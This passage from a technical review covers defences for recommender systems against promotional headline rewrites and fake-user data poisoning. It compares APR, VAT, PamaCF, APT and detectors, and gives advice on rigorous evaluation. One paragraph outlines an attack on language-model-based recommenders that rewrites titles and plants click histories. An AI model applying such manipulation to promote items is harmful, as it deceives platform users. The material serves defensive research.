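A rewrite with no systematic effect would improve the rank about half the time, so the plain prompt hardly worked even without a defence. Against LANCE, PACT removed between half and two thirds of the excess over this 50 per cent baseline. The average climb fell from 1,444 places to 205 on NAML and from 959 to 50 on LSTUR, but only from 2,275 to 1,271 on NRMS. PACT did better in all nine combinations than two other defences that also train on rewritten headlines.

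Removing the two LANCE sources from the stock and then attacking with LANCE raised the percentages by only 0.5 or 0.6 points, and the same test with ATR-2FT raised them by 0.4 or 0.5. This is reasonable evidence that PACT learns something common to promotional rewrites. The quality of the training attacks also mattered. With equal numbers of rewrites, the four fine-tuned sources protected all three recommenders better than the twelve prompts did, as one would expect if stronger attacks bring training closer to the worst case.

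Chen and colleagues also retrained both fine-tuned attacks against the defended models, with almost no gain. In four of the six combinations of attack and recommender, the average climb was slightly smaller than with the original attack. For LANCE on NRMS, it fell from 1,271 places to 1,249. An adapted attack should do at least as well as the original, because the attacker can reuse the old rewrites, so the retrained attacks had not found the best rewrites available.

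The abstract describes accuracy on clean data as virtually intact, but the results in the accuracy table are for headlines rewritten by LANCE. On those headlines, NDCG at 10 changed by −0.3 per cent for NAML, −0.8 per cent for NRMS and +0.5 per cent for LSTUR.

### Choosing the worst of a fixed set

A trainer can get closer to the inner maximisation by scoring every stored rewrite and training on the most harmful one. Wang and colleagues did this for video covers and titles, where the edits are also largely discrete. They prepared 12 edits for each of 8,000 pairings of a video with an unrelated group of users. Every three epochs, they used the current model to find the edit that most raised the video's score with that group. Training on these edits reduced the attack gain from 29.2 to 16.4 points and lowered NDCG by 14 per cent, about the same trade-off as UAT-MC. Unlike UAT-MC, it also worked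 against the new keywords and fonts, reducing the gain from 17.9 to 10.0 points.

It is less certain that choosing the worst edit made the difference. In a single run, training on a random edit from each set left a gain of 23.6 points, compared with 19.6 when training on the worst edit. Repeated runs of the same method differed by about 6 points, so the experiment is too small to show whether this 4-point difference is real.

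The form of the penalty mattered far more. When Wang and colleagues penalised only increases in the score, the model learned to give lower scores to anything that looked edited. A video then fell 39.6 percentile points if its creator merely repeated its title on the cover, compared with 6.7 points when training penalised both increases and decreases. PACT's squared difference also penalises both.

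### Recommenders built on language models

The news recommenders in these experiments use a small, frozen language model only to represent words. Newer systems give a large language model the titles of items and a user's history, and let it produce the recommendations. Adversarial training of such systems appears to be rare in work from 2025 and 2026, though there may be examples. *GuardAgent* (2026) defends these systems by detecting promotional text, and its tests cover attacks that alter single characters, words or whole sentences in a title, and one that rewrites the item's description. PACT's penalty needs only a score for each version of an item, so it could in principle apply here too, but every comparison would require further runs of a much larger model.

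Attacks are also becoming harder to defend against by training on rewritten text alone. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites the target item's title in the style of items the system already favours, while keeping the meaning close to the original. The attack also plants plausible click histories containing the target, so that the model learns to associate it with other items. Training only on altered titles would not address these planted histories.

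## Training against fake users in the data

An attacker who plants fake click histories in a recommender's training data reverses the order of moves in the min-max game. The attacker registers the fake users first, and the platform then fits its model to all the data, including the fake histories.

### Why the standard game fits poorly

The poisoner's problem is

max over F of harm(θ*(F)), where θ*(F) is the θ that minimises loss(genuine data + F; θ).

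Here F is the set of fake users, and harm measures what the attacker wants to increase, such as the share of users whose top ten includes his corkscrew. This is a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The minimisation is now inside the maximisation, and the two have different objectives. Training fits the model to every fake click as if it were a real choice, so lowering the loss helps the attacker.

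The platform trains its model after the attacker adds fake users, but this gives it little advantage because it doesn't know which users are fake and runs its usual training procedure. An attacker who can guess that procedure can predict the result and plan for it. The platform chooses the procedure before the attack, so a defence has to change how the model trains or what it trains on.

Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, model a repeated game between a recommender that does not account for attacks and an adversary who generates fake users. The recommender minimises its prediction error over all the ratings it has. The adversary wants the fake users' ratings to resemble those of real users and to have a particular effect, such as lowering the predicted score of a rival's product among chosen users. The game is general-sum because one player's loss is not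 the negative of the other's, so both can do well at once. For example, if the fake users' other ratings are easy to predict, the recommender's average error can fall while the adversary gets the effect he wants.

The size of the shift also differs. APR prepares the model for a limited shift in every embedding, whereas fake users can almost entirely determine one place's embedding while barely moving most others. In the Gowalla experiments described below, fake users equal to 1 per cent of the 29,858 genuine ones number about 300. An obscure place in those data may have only ten or so genuine visitors, so if all the fake users visit it, they outnumber its genuine visitors by about thirty to one.

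*Fight Fire with Fire* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2021) concludes that small perturbations of parameters or inputs do not match how poisoning works, and that training against them performs poorly for models that fit their data very well. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) disagrees, arguing that fake users do their damage mainly through the learned embeddings, so a model that tolerates perturbed embeddings should also tolerate poisoning.

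### Adding simulated users who help

Wu and colleagues propose adversarial poisoning training (APT), which changes the training data instead of the embeddings. The platform adds simulated users, called ERM users, chosen to lower the model's loss. The name comes from empirical risk minimisation, which means fitting a model to minimise its average loss on its data. APT injects users as an attacker does, but for the opposite purpose. Although it is called adversarial, APT does not search for a worst case, because the choice of users and the fitting of the model both lower the loss.

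Extra simulated users could help by diluting the fake ratings. Suppose five genuine customers rate a corkscrew 2 out of 5 and two fake customers rate it 5. The average is 2.86. Adding five simulated customers who also rate it 2 would lower the average to 2.5, because the fake customers would then account for two of twelve ratings instead of two of seven.

The simulated users may copy the fake ones, because the platform can't tell who is genuine and has to judge the simulated users by a loss that includes the planted ratings. In the example, the whole-number rating closest to the poisoned average is 3, and five simulated ratings of 3 would raise the average slightly, to 2.92. When only 1 per cent of users are fake, genuine users' ratings should dominate the loss across a whole catalogue, but an obscure target item with mostly fake interactions could be an exception.

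Choosing the simulated users is another bi-level problem, since the effect of adding one is known only after retraining the model. APT avoids most of this retraining by estimating each user's influence on the loss. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems*, a later journal version of the work, does this with influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the loss at the current model to predict how the fit would change. Suppose a model consists of one number, the average of five ratings, currently 3. Adding a rating of 5 would move it to 3.33, while the influence estimate is 3.4. For two added ratings of 5, the true value is 3.57 and the estimate is 3.8, so the approximation gets worse as the data change more. The same paper also uses influence estimates to choose harmful fake users for an attack.

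Wu and colleagues tested APT against five poisoning attacks on four data sets and report that it improved robustness significantly more than the defences they compared it with. They also prove that APT can raise an upper bound on robustness. A higher bound makes a more robust model possible, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. The experiments on VAT and PamaCF described below don't include APT, so they don't show how it compares with either method.

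In *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also add data, but they take it from the models' own predictions. Their method trains three recommenders together. In each round, the predicted ratings that two of them agree on become extra training data for the third. They argue that recommenders are easy to mislead because most users have rated so few items, and that reliable extra ratings partly make up for this shortage. The method made the models more robust on three data sets. It doesn't delete data or need a perturbation budget, which they consider hard to set. However, if the same fake users have misled two of the models, those two can agree on a wrong rating, and the third then learns the error as well.

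### Which genuine users an attack reaches

APR gives every embedding the same budget, but a promotion attack usually reaches only a minority of users. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, argue that a large budget therefore harms recommendations for the many users the attack would not reach, while a small one leaves the rest exposed. They looked for a way to tell the two groups apart without knowing which item the attacker wants to promote.

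They first checked whether the same users are vulnerable throughout training. They poisoned the Gowalla data with two simple attacks and trained matrix factorisation and LightGCN recommenders for 300 epochs. LightGCN computes each embedding partly from those of neighbouring users and items in the graph of who chose what. Every 30 epochs, they counted a user as affected if any target item was in her top 50 recommendations. Most users were never affected, and almost none were affected at all ten checks. Most of those affected at some point changed status several times, so a fixed list of vulnerable users would soon be out of date.

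They then compared each user's status with her current training loss. With LightGCN on Gowalla, the share of affected users generally fell as the loss rose, so the users the model fitted best were the most likely to see a target item. They attribute this to a chain of connections that a fake user creates. For example, a genuine user and a fake user both visited a café, and the fake user also visited the target. A model that fits the genuine user closely learns this chain and moves her embedding towards the target's. In one case, the cosine similarity between user and target was 0.76 for a well-fitted user and 0.53 for a poorly fitted one.

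This is a correlation, and other differences between users could contribute to it. A user's loss depends on how many places she has visited and how popular those places are, and either could directly affect her exposure to an attack. Many users with a low loss were not affected. Even so, the loss is a convenient signal because training already computes it and its value changes as the model changes.

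### A separate budget for each user

Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) follows APR but replaces the common budget ε with a separate budget for each user. This budget is a shared constant ρ times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how the user's loss compares with the average. The stated aim is to give larger perturbations to well-fitted users, who have a low loss, and smaller ones to the rest.

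The formula printed in the paper appears to do the reverse. It takes the difference between the user's loss and the mean loss, divides it by the mean, takes the reciprocal and applies the sigmoid function.

| User's loss as a multiple of the mean | Factor from the printed formula |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 |

By this formula, users with a loss below the mean get a factor of at most 0.27, and users above the mean get more than 0.5. The factor also jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as the loss passes the mean, so a tiny change in a user's loss could switch that user's perturbation on or off. The error may be only in the printed formula, and the experiments may have used a different one. It is worth comparing the formula with the released code before using VAT.

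On Gowalla, VAT's protection improved as ρ increased and levelled off above about 0.6. With ρ at 0.6, raising the adversarial weight λ above 1 added little protection, and very high values made results more variable and convergence harder.

PamaCF (Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering) sets each user's perturbation budget by the length of the user's embedding. Zhang, Cao and colleagues derive this rule from a simplified recommender with a single item, where each user can tolerate perturbations up to a certain size, and users with longer embeddings can tolerate larger ones. Five users in the Gowalla data also had such limits, which differed from user to user. Their recommendations improved as the perturbations grew towards the limit, then got much worse beyond it.

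The factor is σ((length − average length) / average length). A user whose embedding has average length gets 0.5, one with twice the average length gets 0.73, and one with half the average length gets 0.38. If the average length is 1 and ρ is 0.9, their budgets are 0.45, 0.66 and 0.34. The budget rises more slowly than the length, so the perturbation is about a third as long as the longest of these embeddings but two thirds as long as the shortest.

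Training follows APR, except that the trainer scales all three perturbations in a triple, the user's and both items', to that user's budget. An item's perturbation can therefore be larger in one user's triple than in another's.

APR's fixed budget weakens as embeddings grow, and PamaCF does not solve this. Its factor compares each embedding's length with the average, so doubling every embedding leaves all the budgets unchanged.

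VAT's stated rule and PamaCF's rule may often give larger perturbations to the same users. A long user embedding spreads the user's scores further apart, which gives a low loss if most of the user's pairs are in the right order. VAT's printed formula would instead give these users smaller perturbations. Randomly shuffling the perturbation budgets among users would show how much it matters which users get the large ones.

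### How the methods performed against four attacks

VAT and PamaCF were tested in the same experiments, so their results can be compared. The experiments used Gowalla, Yelp2018 (31,668 users and 38,048 businesses) and MIND, a record of news reading (141,920 users and 36,214 articles). In each case the attacker added 1 per cent as many fake users as there were genuine ones to promote five items, without access to the recommender's structure or parameters. The random and bandwagon attacks build the fake users' histories by simple rules, while the DP and Rev attacks use optimisation.

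The table gives the target hit ratio at 50 for matrix factorisation, in per cent. This is the share of genuine users who had the target item in their top 50 recommendations, counting only users who had not already chosen it and averaging over the five targets. Without an attack, the ratio was 0.000 in every case. The Rev attack needed too much memory to run on MIND.

| Data and attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
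|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Yelp2018, random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Yelp2018, bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Yelp2018, DP | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| Yelp2018, Rev | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
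| MIND, random | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| MIND, DP | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

APR made three of the four attacks on Gowalla more successful. Under the random attack, the ratio rose from 0.148 to 0.201 per cent, or from about 44 genuine users per target to about 60. The five APR runs had a standard deviation of 0.091, so this rise could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation on MIND, where the ratio rose from 0.032 to 0.083 per cent and the standard deviations were only 0.007 and 0.013. APR also doubled the success of the Rev attack on Gowalla, from 0.210 to 0.426 per cent, when the recommender was NeurMF, which scores items with a neural network instead of an inner product.

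In other cases APR helped a great deal, cutting the success of the DP attack on Gowalla by 83 per cent. With LightGCN on Yelp2018, it lowered the target hit ratio under the Rev attack from 1.761 to 1.139 per cent. Across all 26 combinations of data, recommender and attack in the two papers, APR lowered the target hit ratio in 20, raised it in five and left it unchanged in one. This supports the view that robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to poisoning, but not reliably. *Improving the Shortest Plank* describes adversarial training as a stable defence across attacks, but APR's results are less consistent than that.

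Lengthening all the embeddings equally can't push a target out of the top 50, so longer embeddings alone can't explain these gains. They could explain the gains when the attacker perturbed the embeddings themselves.

VAT had a lower target hit ratio than APR in all 22 combinations where both were tested, though the difference was sometimes tiny. PamaCF matched or beat VAT in all 15 combinations that the papers have in common, by a large margin in several. One of these was the random attack on Gowalla, where VAT's result was within about one standard deviation of the result with no defence. VAT remained effective against a DP attack adapted to the defence. Both methods did better than the other defences when the targets were popular items.

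*Improving the Shortest Plank* reports that VAT cut the target hit ratio by an average of 21.53 per cent compared with the best alternative in each case. That average matches the paper's table only if the two cases, out of 22, in which another defence did better than VAT are counted as zero. Counting them as losses lowers it to about 18 per cent. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* gives PamaCF's average cut as 44.92 per cent in its introduction and 49.92 per cent in its results. Its eleven matrix-factorisation results average about 49 per cent. For some attacks on Gowalla, every earlier method made things worse, so the best alternative was no defence at all.

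One of those earlier methods was SharpCF, the substitute for APR that needs less computation. On Gowalla it increased the success of all four attacks, for example from 0.246 to 0.350 per cent under Rev. On Yelp2018 it made almost no difference.

### Finding the fake users instead

If a platform can find and remove the fake users, the planted pattern largely disappears and the genuine users need no perturbations. But fake users are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector can remove more genuine users than fakes. In the Gowalla data, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine users would remove about 270 fakes and nearly 1,500 genuine users. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue more generally that detection methods tuned to catch most fakes inevitably delete normal data.

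The VAT experiments included GraphRfi, which combines a graph network with a random forest to identify fraudsters during training. They also included StDenoise, which filters out individual interactions where the user's and item's embeddings are too dissimilar, rather than looking for fake users. The table gives the target hit ratio at 50 for LightGCN, in per cent.

| Data and attack | No defence | StDenoise | GraphRfi | APR | VAT |
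|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.639 | 0.334 | 0.710 | 0.332 | 0.259 |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.231 | 0.585 | 0.228 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.718 | 1.304 | 0.564 | 0.655 | 0.456 |
| Yelp2018, random | 0.381 | 0.058 | 0.434 | 0.291 | 0.082 |
| Yelp2018, bandwagon | 1.286 | 1.609 | 0.958 | 1.052 | 0.694 |
| Yelp2018, DP | 0.451 | 3.939 | 0.581 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
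| Yelp2018, Rev | 1.761 | 5.965 | 1.597 | 1.139 | 0.927 |

StDenoise did best against the random attack on Yelp2018, where the fake users' other choices were inconsistent and easy to filter out. Against the Rev attack on the same data, it more than tripled the target's exposure. Fake histories built by optimisation are probably consistent enough to pass such a filter, which then removes unusual genuine choices and leaves the fakes with more influence.

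GraphRfi learns from labelled examples of fake users, and in these experiments all the examples came from the random attack. On Gowalla it more than halved the success of that attack but made the bandwagon attack slightly more successful. On Yelp2018 it failed against the random attack and gave some protection against bandwagon and Rev, so the match between training and attack doesn't explain all the results. APR did better than GraphRfi in 17 of the 26 combinations in the two papers, and VAT did better than GraphRfi in all 22 that included it.

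*Improving the Shortest Plank* gave GraphRfi correct labels, which a real platform may not have. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) traces GraphRfi's weakness to its need for correct labels. Some users labelled genuine will be undetected fakes, and training on them makes the detector accept more users like them. The paper proposes a detector that allows for uncertain labels and can be added to different recommenders, and reports that it outperformed other defences under attack.

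Detectors can also use a language model to judge, from what the items are, whether a user's choices make sense together. LLM4Dec, one such detector, comes from the work on LoRec, a defence for recommenders that predict a user's next item from a sequence. It needs text about each item, so the two 2024 papers could test it only on the MIND news data. With matrix factorisation, it cut the ratio under the random attack from 0.032 to 0.020 per cent, compared with 0.026 for VAT and 0.012 for PamaCF. It was weaker against the bandwagon attack, where the ratio was 0.083 per cent, compared with 0.068 for APR and 0.016 for PamaCF. It had been trained only on examples of random attacks, so a wider set might have helped. LoRec itself is hard to extend to recommenders that ignore the order of clicks, so these results don't compare LoRec with adversarial training.

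*Is there a bottom line for poisoning?* describes attacks that cost little, need little knowledge of the platform and are hard to detect because the fake users imitate ordinary behaviour. Adversarial training has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on what the fake users look like, but it leaves them in the data, where they continue to influence every later version of the model.

The two approaches can work together, since removing the obvious fakes leaves a smaller shift for training to withstand. Long, Chen and Chen, in *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*, consider VAT and combine adversarial training with data cleaning. A platform can also act after training. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) proposes briefly retraining the model on data close to a particular user just before it makes her recommendations,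 to remove some of the fake users' influence on them. This works with any recommender and doesn't change its normal training, but it adds computation while the user waits.

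## Testing whether the defence holds

Anyone judging a claimed defence should first write down what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and then check that the test used that attacker. The results for APR show how misleading the wrong test can be. In tests by He and colleagues, APR models kept most of their NDCG when an attacker perturbed their embeddings. But in later experiments, also on Gowalla data, APR made three of four fake-user attacks on matrix factorisation more successful.

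### Match the test to the attacker

| Claimed protection | What the tester changes | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Against fake users | Adds fake users, then trains the model again | How many genuine users see the target item |
| Against doctored listings | Edits the real picture or text and puts it through the platform's own processing | How many genuine users see the target item |
| Against misclicks | Replaces items in a user's click history | Accuracy for that user |
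| Against shifted embeddings | Perturbs the trained embeddings in several steps | Accuracy over all users |

Papers define the labels for an attacker's knowledge differently. Cheng and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the recommender's structure and parameters, grey-box if the attacker knows the algorithm but not the parameters, and black-box if the attacker knows neither. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the genuine users' data but knows nothing about the recommender. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who has part of the data and also knows nothing about the recommender. A paper's list of what the attacker had is therefore a better guide than its label.

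Which score to use depends on the attacker's aim. In the VAT experiments, the random attack on undefended matrix factorisation put target items into recommendation lists where they had never appeared, but it lowered the ordinary hit ratio at 20 on Gowalla only from 11.35 to 11.31 per cent.

### Turn the percentages into people

The target hit ratio measures promotion directly. Zhang and colleagues define it as

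T-HR@k = (1/|T|) × the sum over targets t in T of [ number of users in U∖Uₜ with t in their top k ] / |U∖Uₜ|.

T is the set of target items, U is the set of genuine users, and Uₜ is the set of genuine users who had already chosen item t. The formula leaves out the users in Uₜ because the attacker gains nothing from showing them the item again.

Gowalla has 29,858 genuine users, and so few of them had chosen the obscure targets that multiplying a percentage by the full number gives an accurate enough count of people. With matrix factorisation and no defence, the random attack's 0.148 per cent is about 44 people per target, compared with about 60 under APR and 36 under VAT. The paper gives VAT's advantage over the best alternative as 18.49 per cent, which is about eight people per target. With LightGCN, VAT's advantage over APR under the same attack is 0.22 per cent, or less than a tenth of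 one person per target.

A result that depends on eight people in a data set of 30,000 is poor evidence of what would happen on a service with 30 million users. Small counts can still matter on a platform that large, because if 0.148 per cent held, the item would reach about 44,000 users.

A place in the top 50 may also be worth little if users look only at the first ten, so Zhang and colleagues report NDCG for the target items as well. For the undefended model above, it was 0.036 per cent. Dividing this by the T-HR gives 0.24 per hit, the score for an item ranked about 16th.

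### Compare the difference with the spread between runs

Training starts from random numbers, so repeated runs give different results, and papers usually report the standard deviation after a ± sign. For the random attack on Gowalla, the result is 0.201 ± 0.091 per cent (60 ± 27 people) with APR and 0.148 ± 0.030 per cent (44 ± 9 people) with no defence.

To judge the difference of 16, the tester needs its standard error, which estimates how much the difference typically varies by chance. With five runs of each model, this is √(27² + 9²)/√5, or about 13 people. A difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, and with so few runs the threshold should be a little higher. The table applies the same calculation to four comparisons with an undefended model.

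| Defence and test | Change per target, in people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| APR, Gowalla, matrix factorisation, random attack | +16 | 13 |
| VAT, Gowalla, matrix factorisation, random attack | −8 | 5 |
| VAT, Gowalla, matrix factorisation, Rev attack | −43 | 14 |
| VAT, Yelp2018, LightGCN, Rev attack | −264 | 56 |

The first two differences are too small to support a conclusion, but the last two are fairly convincing. A small difference is stronger evidence if it recurs in many settings. VAT had a lower target hit ratio than APR in every combination tested. This would be unlikely by chance, although the combinations are not independent because they share data.

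Anyone judging the defence should also check what varied between the runs. If every run uses the same five targets, the spread in results reflects only the randomness of training, and five other targets might give different results. Xie and colleagues followed better practice by drawing new targets, starting points for the fake users and random seeds in each of ten runs.

### Vary the target, the number of fake users and the recommender

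Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on items so obscure that nobody saw them before the attack. Xie and colleagues attacked both popular and unpopular items in MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings from 6,040 users. With a BPR recommender, their strongest attack raised the share of users with a popular target in their top 20 from 4.67 to 8.40 per cent, and with an unpopular target from 0.29 to 0.62 per cent. The unpopular item gained more in relative terms (114 per cent against 80) but reached only about 20 more people, compared with about 225 for the popular one. A defence tested only on obscure items has therefore been tested only against attacks that reach few people.

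Since popular items also appear in lists without an attack, the tester must subtract that baseline. Cheng and colleagues describe a score that does this:

1 − (hit ratio with defence − clean hit ratio) / (hit ratio under attack − clean hit ratio).

A score of 1 means that the defence removed everything the attack had gained, 0 that it removed nothing, and a negative score that it increased the attack's gain. If a target reaches 5 per cent of users before the attack, 9 per cent after it and 6 per cent with the defence, the score is 0.75, although the hit ratio has fallen by only a third. APR's score for the random attack on Gowalla is −0.36.

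The number of fake users should match what a real attacker could afford. The VAT and PamaCF tests used 1 per cent of the genuine users, about 300 accounts on Gowalla. Mao and colleagues point out that on a platform with a million users, 1 per cent is 10,000 accounts, which few attackers could create and run, while 0.05 per cent is 500. A useful test includes several numbers of fake users, from one small enough to be cheap to one large enough to defeat the defence, to show where protection ends.

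The choice of recommender can reverse a result. Under the random attack on Gowalla, APR performed worse than no defence with matrix factorisation but much better than no defence with LightGCN.

### A library for running the tests

Results from two papers are hard to compare if each prepared its data and fake users differently. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues released ShillingREC, a library that runs attacks and recommenders under the same settings. The tester names a data set, an attack and a recommender in a configuration file. The library then prepares the data, adds the fake users, trains the recommender and records the scores. It stores each poisoned data set, so the tester can use the same fake users against every recommender.

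Two libraries from 2023, RecAd and ARLib, already did part of this testing. Cheng and colleagues say that RecAd mainly covers attacks on star ratings, and that ARLib converts such attacks to work on clicks, which may be unfair to attacks designed for ratings. ShillingREC keeps ratings and clicks separate. Its recommenders include matrix factorisation, NeuMF (a neural version of matrix factorisation), LightGCN, and SGL, which adds self-supervised learning to a graph recommender. Its published experiments include no adversarially trained model, so anyone testing such a defence has to add one.

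Those experiments show how much the base model and the data affect an attack. The table gives the percentage of users with a target item in their top 50 under AUSH, a 2020 attack that generates fake users with a GAN. Without an attack, no figure was above 2.2 per cent.

| Recommender | ML-100K | ML-1M | CiaoDVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 54.3 | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| NeuMF | 43.0 | 5.8 | 98.9 |
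| LightGCN | 51.0 | 1.3 | 21.0 |
| SGL | 5.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

LightGCN looks almost immune on ML-1M, but on ML-100K, a smaller set of ratings from the same film site, it showed the target to half of the users. Cheng and colleagues conclude that SGL is the most robust of the four, which holds under the AUSH attack. But under RevAdv, which the VAT experiments call Rev, SGL showed the target to 41.3 per cent of CiaoDVD users. A tester who ran only one of these attacks would have reached a different conclusion about SGL.

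The settings make these figures a poor guide to a real platform. The fake users numbered 20 per cent of the users in the training data, twenty times the share in the VAT tests. There were also very few target items, about six on ML-1M and one on ML-100K, so a single unusual item could determine a whole column of results. The library is more useful for repeating tests under chosen conditions than for its published rankings.

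### Attack the defence with knowledge of it

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. A test without one may measure only how poorly an attack transfers from one model to another. Xie and colleagues tested the RevAdv attack on MovieLens-1M, using fake users designed for one recommender. The attack raised the target item's hit ratio at 10 by 32 per cent on that recommender, but by only 16 to 22 per cent on three others. Adversarial training also changes the recommender, so an attack designed for the undefended version may work less well even if the new model is no safer against an attack designed for it.

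To adapt a poisoning attack to the defence, the attacker simulates the platform's training, including the defence, each time he evaluates a set of fake users. For VAT, he has to reproduce the perturbations and each user's changing budget. He then adjusts the fake users to promote his item in the resulting model.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the DP attack and tested it with matrix factorisation on Gowalla. They write that VAT performs better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one, but the figures support a narrower claim.

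| T-HR@50 | Ordinary DP attack | Adaptive DP attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best other defence | 0.034 ± 0.021 | 0.049 ± 0.024 |
| VAT | 0.028 ± 0.007 | 0.033 ± 0.004 |

VAT's lead over the best other defence grew from 16.77 to 32.72 per cent. But the adaptive attack reached about 10 people per target, compared with 8 for the ordinary one, a difference within the spread between runs.

As with the rewriters retrained against PACT, an adaptive attack should never do worse than the ordinary one. If it does the same or worse, either the ordinary attack was already close to the best possible or the search for a better one failed. Such searches fail easily because the attacker has to work back through a long training run to find how each fake click affects the final ranking, and the defence's own perturbations make that calculation noisier.

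The VAT test gives little reason to prefer the first explanation. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they adapted the DP attack, which APR and VAT had already handled best on Gowalla. They left the Rev attack unadapted because it depends closely on the loss function. Rev had been much harder to stop on the same data, reaching about 31 people per target despite VAT.

A tester can check whether the search for an adaptive attack worked by evaluating the ordinary fake users on that attack's own objective. If they score better than the adapted ones, the search has failed. She can also give the search more steps and starting points until its success stops rising. For each target, she should then report whichever attack did more harm.

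### Other reasons to doubt a good result

A model that withstands a one-step gradient attack may still fail against a multi-step one, as APR did on LastFM. A model may also appear more robust only because its embeddings grew while the perturbation size ε stayed fixed. Both problems arise in tests that perturb embeddings, but tests that inject fake users can be just as misleading.

A defence may appear to hold only because the attack was too weak. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on ML-1M, matrix factorisation placed the target items in the top 50 for 0.76 per cent of users without an attack and 0.62 per cent under the RevAdv attack, so any defence would have passed that test. The tester should show that an attack works on an undefended model before testing a defence with it. The attack's success should also rise as the attacker gets more fake users, and with enough of them it should succeed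 against almost any model that learns from clicks. If it never does, the test is probably faulty.

A defence can also get a low target hit ratio by hiding obscure items in general. On LastFM, APR recommended far fewer different items than ordinary training did, even without an attack. Such a model would keep the corkscrew with 300 fake buyers out of recommendation lists, but it might also keep out a new kettle with 300 real ones. The tester can check this by following items that gained genuine users late in the data. If the defence delays their rise as much as it delays the target's, it isn't distinguishing fake popularity from real.

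### How defences fared against attacks from 2025 and 2026

Xie and colleagues' method strengthens older attacks so that they carry over better to recommenders the attacker has never seen. They tested it on MovieLens-1M against three defences: PCA, which detects and removes fake users; APT, which adds simulated users; and PamaCF, which trains on perturbed embeddings. They used about 60 fake users. The table gives the target items' hit ratio at 10, in per cent. The first column of figures is for the older attack, and the others are for its strengthened version.

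| Recommender and attack | Older, no defence | New, no defence | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, RevAdv | 1.25 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| BPR, RAPU | 1.21 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.59 | 1.47 |
| BPR, DADA | 1.38 | 1.94 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| LightGCN, RevAdv | 1.86 | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.53 | 2.16 |
| LightGCN, RAPU | 1.91 | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.47 | 2.23 |
| LightGCN, DADA | 2.11 | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.19 | 2.04 |

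PamaCF did best in every row, lowering the hit ratio by 11 to 19 per cent, compared with 2 to 15 per cent for APT and 2 to 11 per cent for PCA. In five of the six rows, the new attack still did better against PamaCF than the older attack did against no defence. PamaCF also did best against attacks aimed at users of one sex, cutting their scores by 17 to 39 per cent.

These percentages understate the protection, because some users would have seen the targets anyway. The defence results include no clean baseline, but Xie and colleagues report elsewhere that the older RevAdv attack raised the hit ratio by 16 per cent with BPR and 22 per cent with LightGCN. If that holds for these runs, the clean hit ratios were about 1.08 and 1.52 per cent. In that case, PamaCF removed roughly 48 per cent of the new RevAdv attack's gain with BPR and 40 per cent with LightGCN, which is useful protection but leaves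 the attacker with half of the gain or more.

The test was also easy for the defences, since the attacker designed the fake users for an undefended recommender. An attack adapted to the defences might do better. The results come from a single data set and have no ± figures, so small differences between APT and PCA mean little.

Mao and colleagues studied a different threat, an attacker with one to fifteen fake accounts. In their main test on Amazon book data, the attack was aimed at a group of similar readers. It put the target book in the top 20 for 1.14 per cent of them with ten accounts and 0.38 per cent with five, while an older attack reached nobody. All the percentages for these data are whole multiples of 0.0952 per cent, or one person in 1,050, so the group probably had 1,050 members, of whom the attack reached 12 with ten accounts and 4 with five.

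The results for a single fake account are less convincing. On MovieLens-1M, the attack appears to have increased the number of people reached from 67 to 69 with one of the recommenders, but two results for the same recommender without fake users differ by six people. The comparison with the older attack is also uncertain. In a later experiment on the book data, using ten accounts, the older attack reached 0.31 per cent of randomly chosen readers, although it had reached none in an earlier test that appears to have had the same settings.

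The only defences in these experiments are detectors. One published detector had an AUC of at most 0.22. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0.22, the detector usually rated the fake users as less suspicious. Reversing its ratings would have given an AUC of at least 0.78, but a platform would have no reason to do so in advance. A simple statistical detector reached 0.72 with ten accounts and 0.67 with five.

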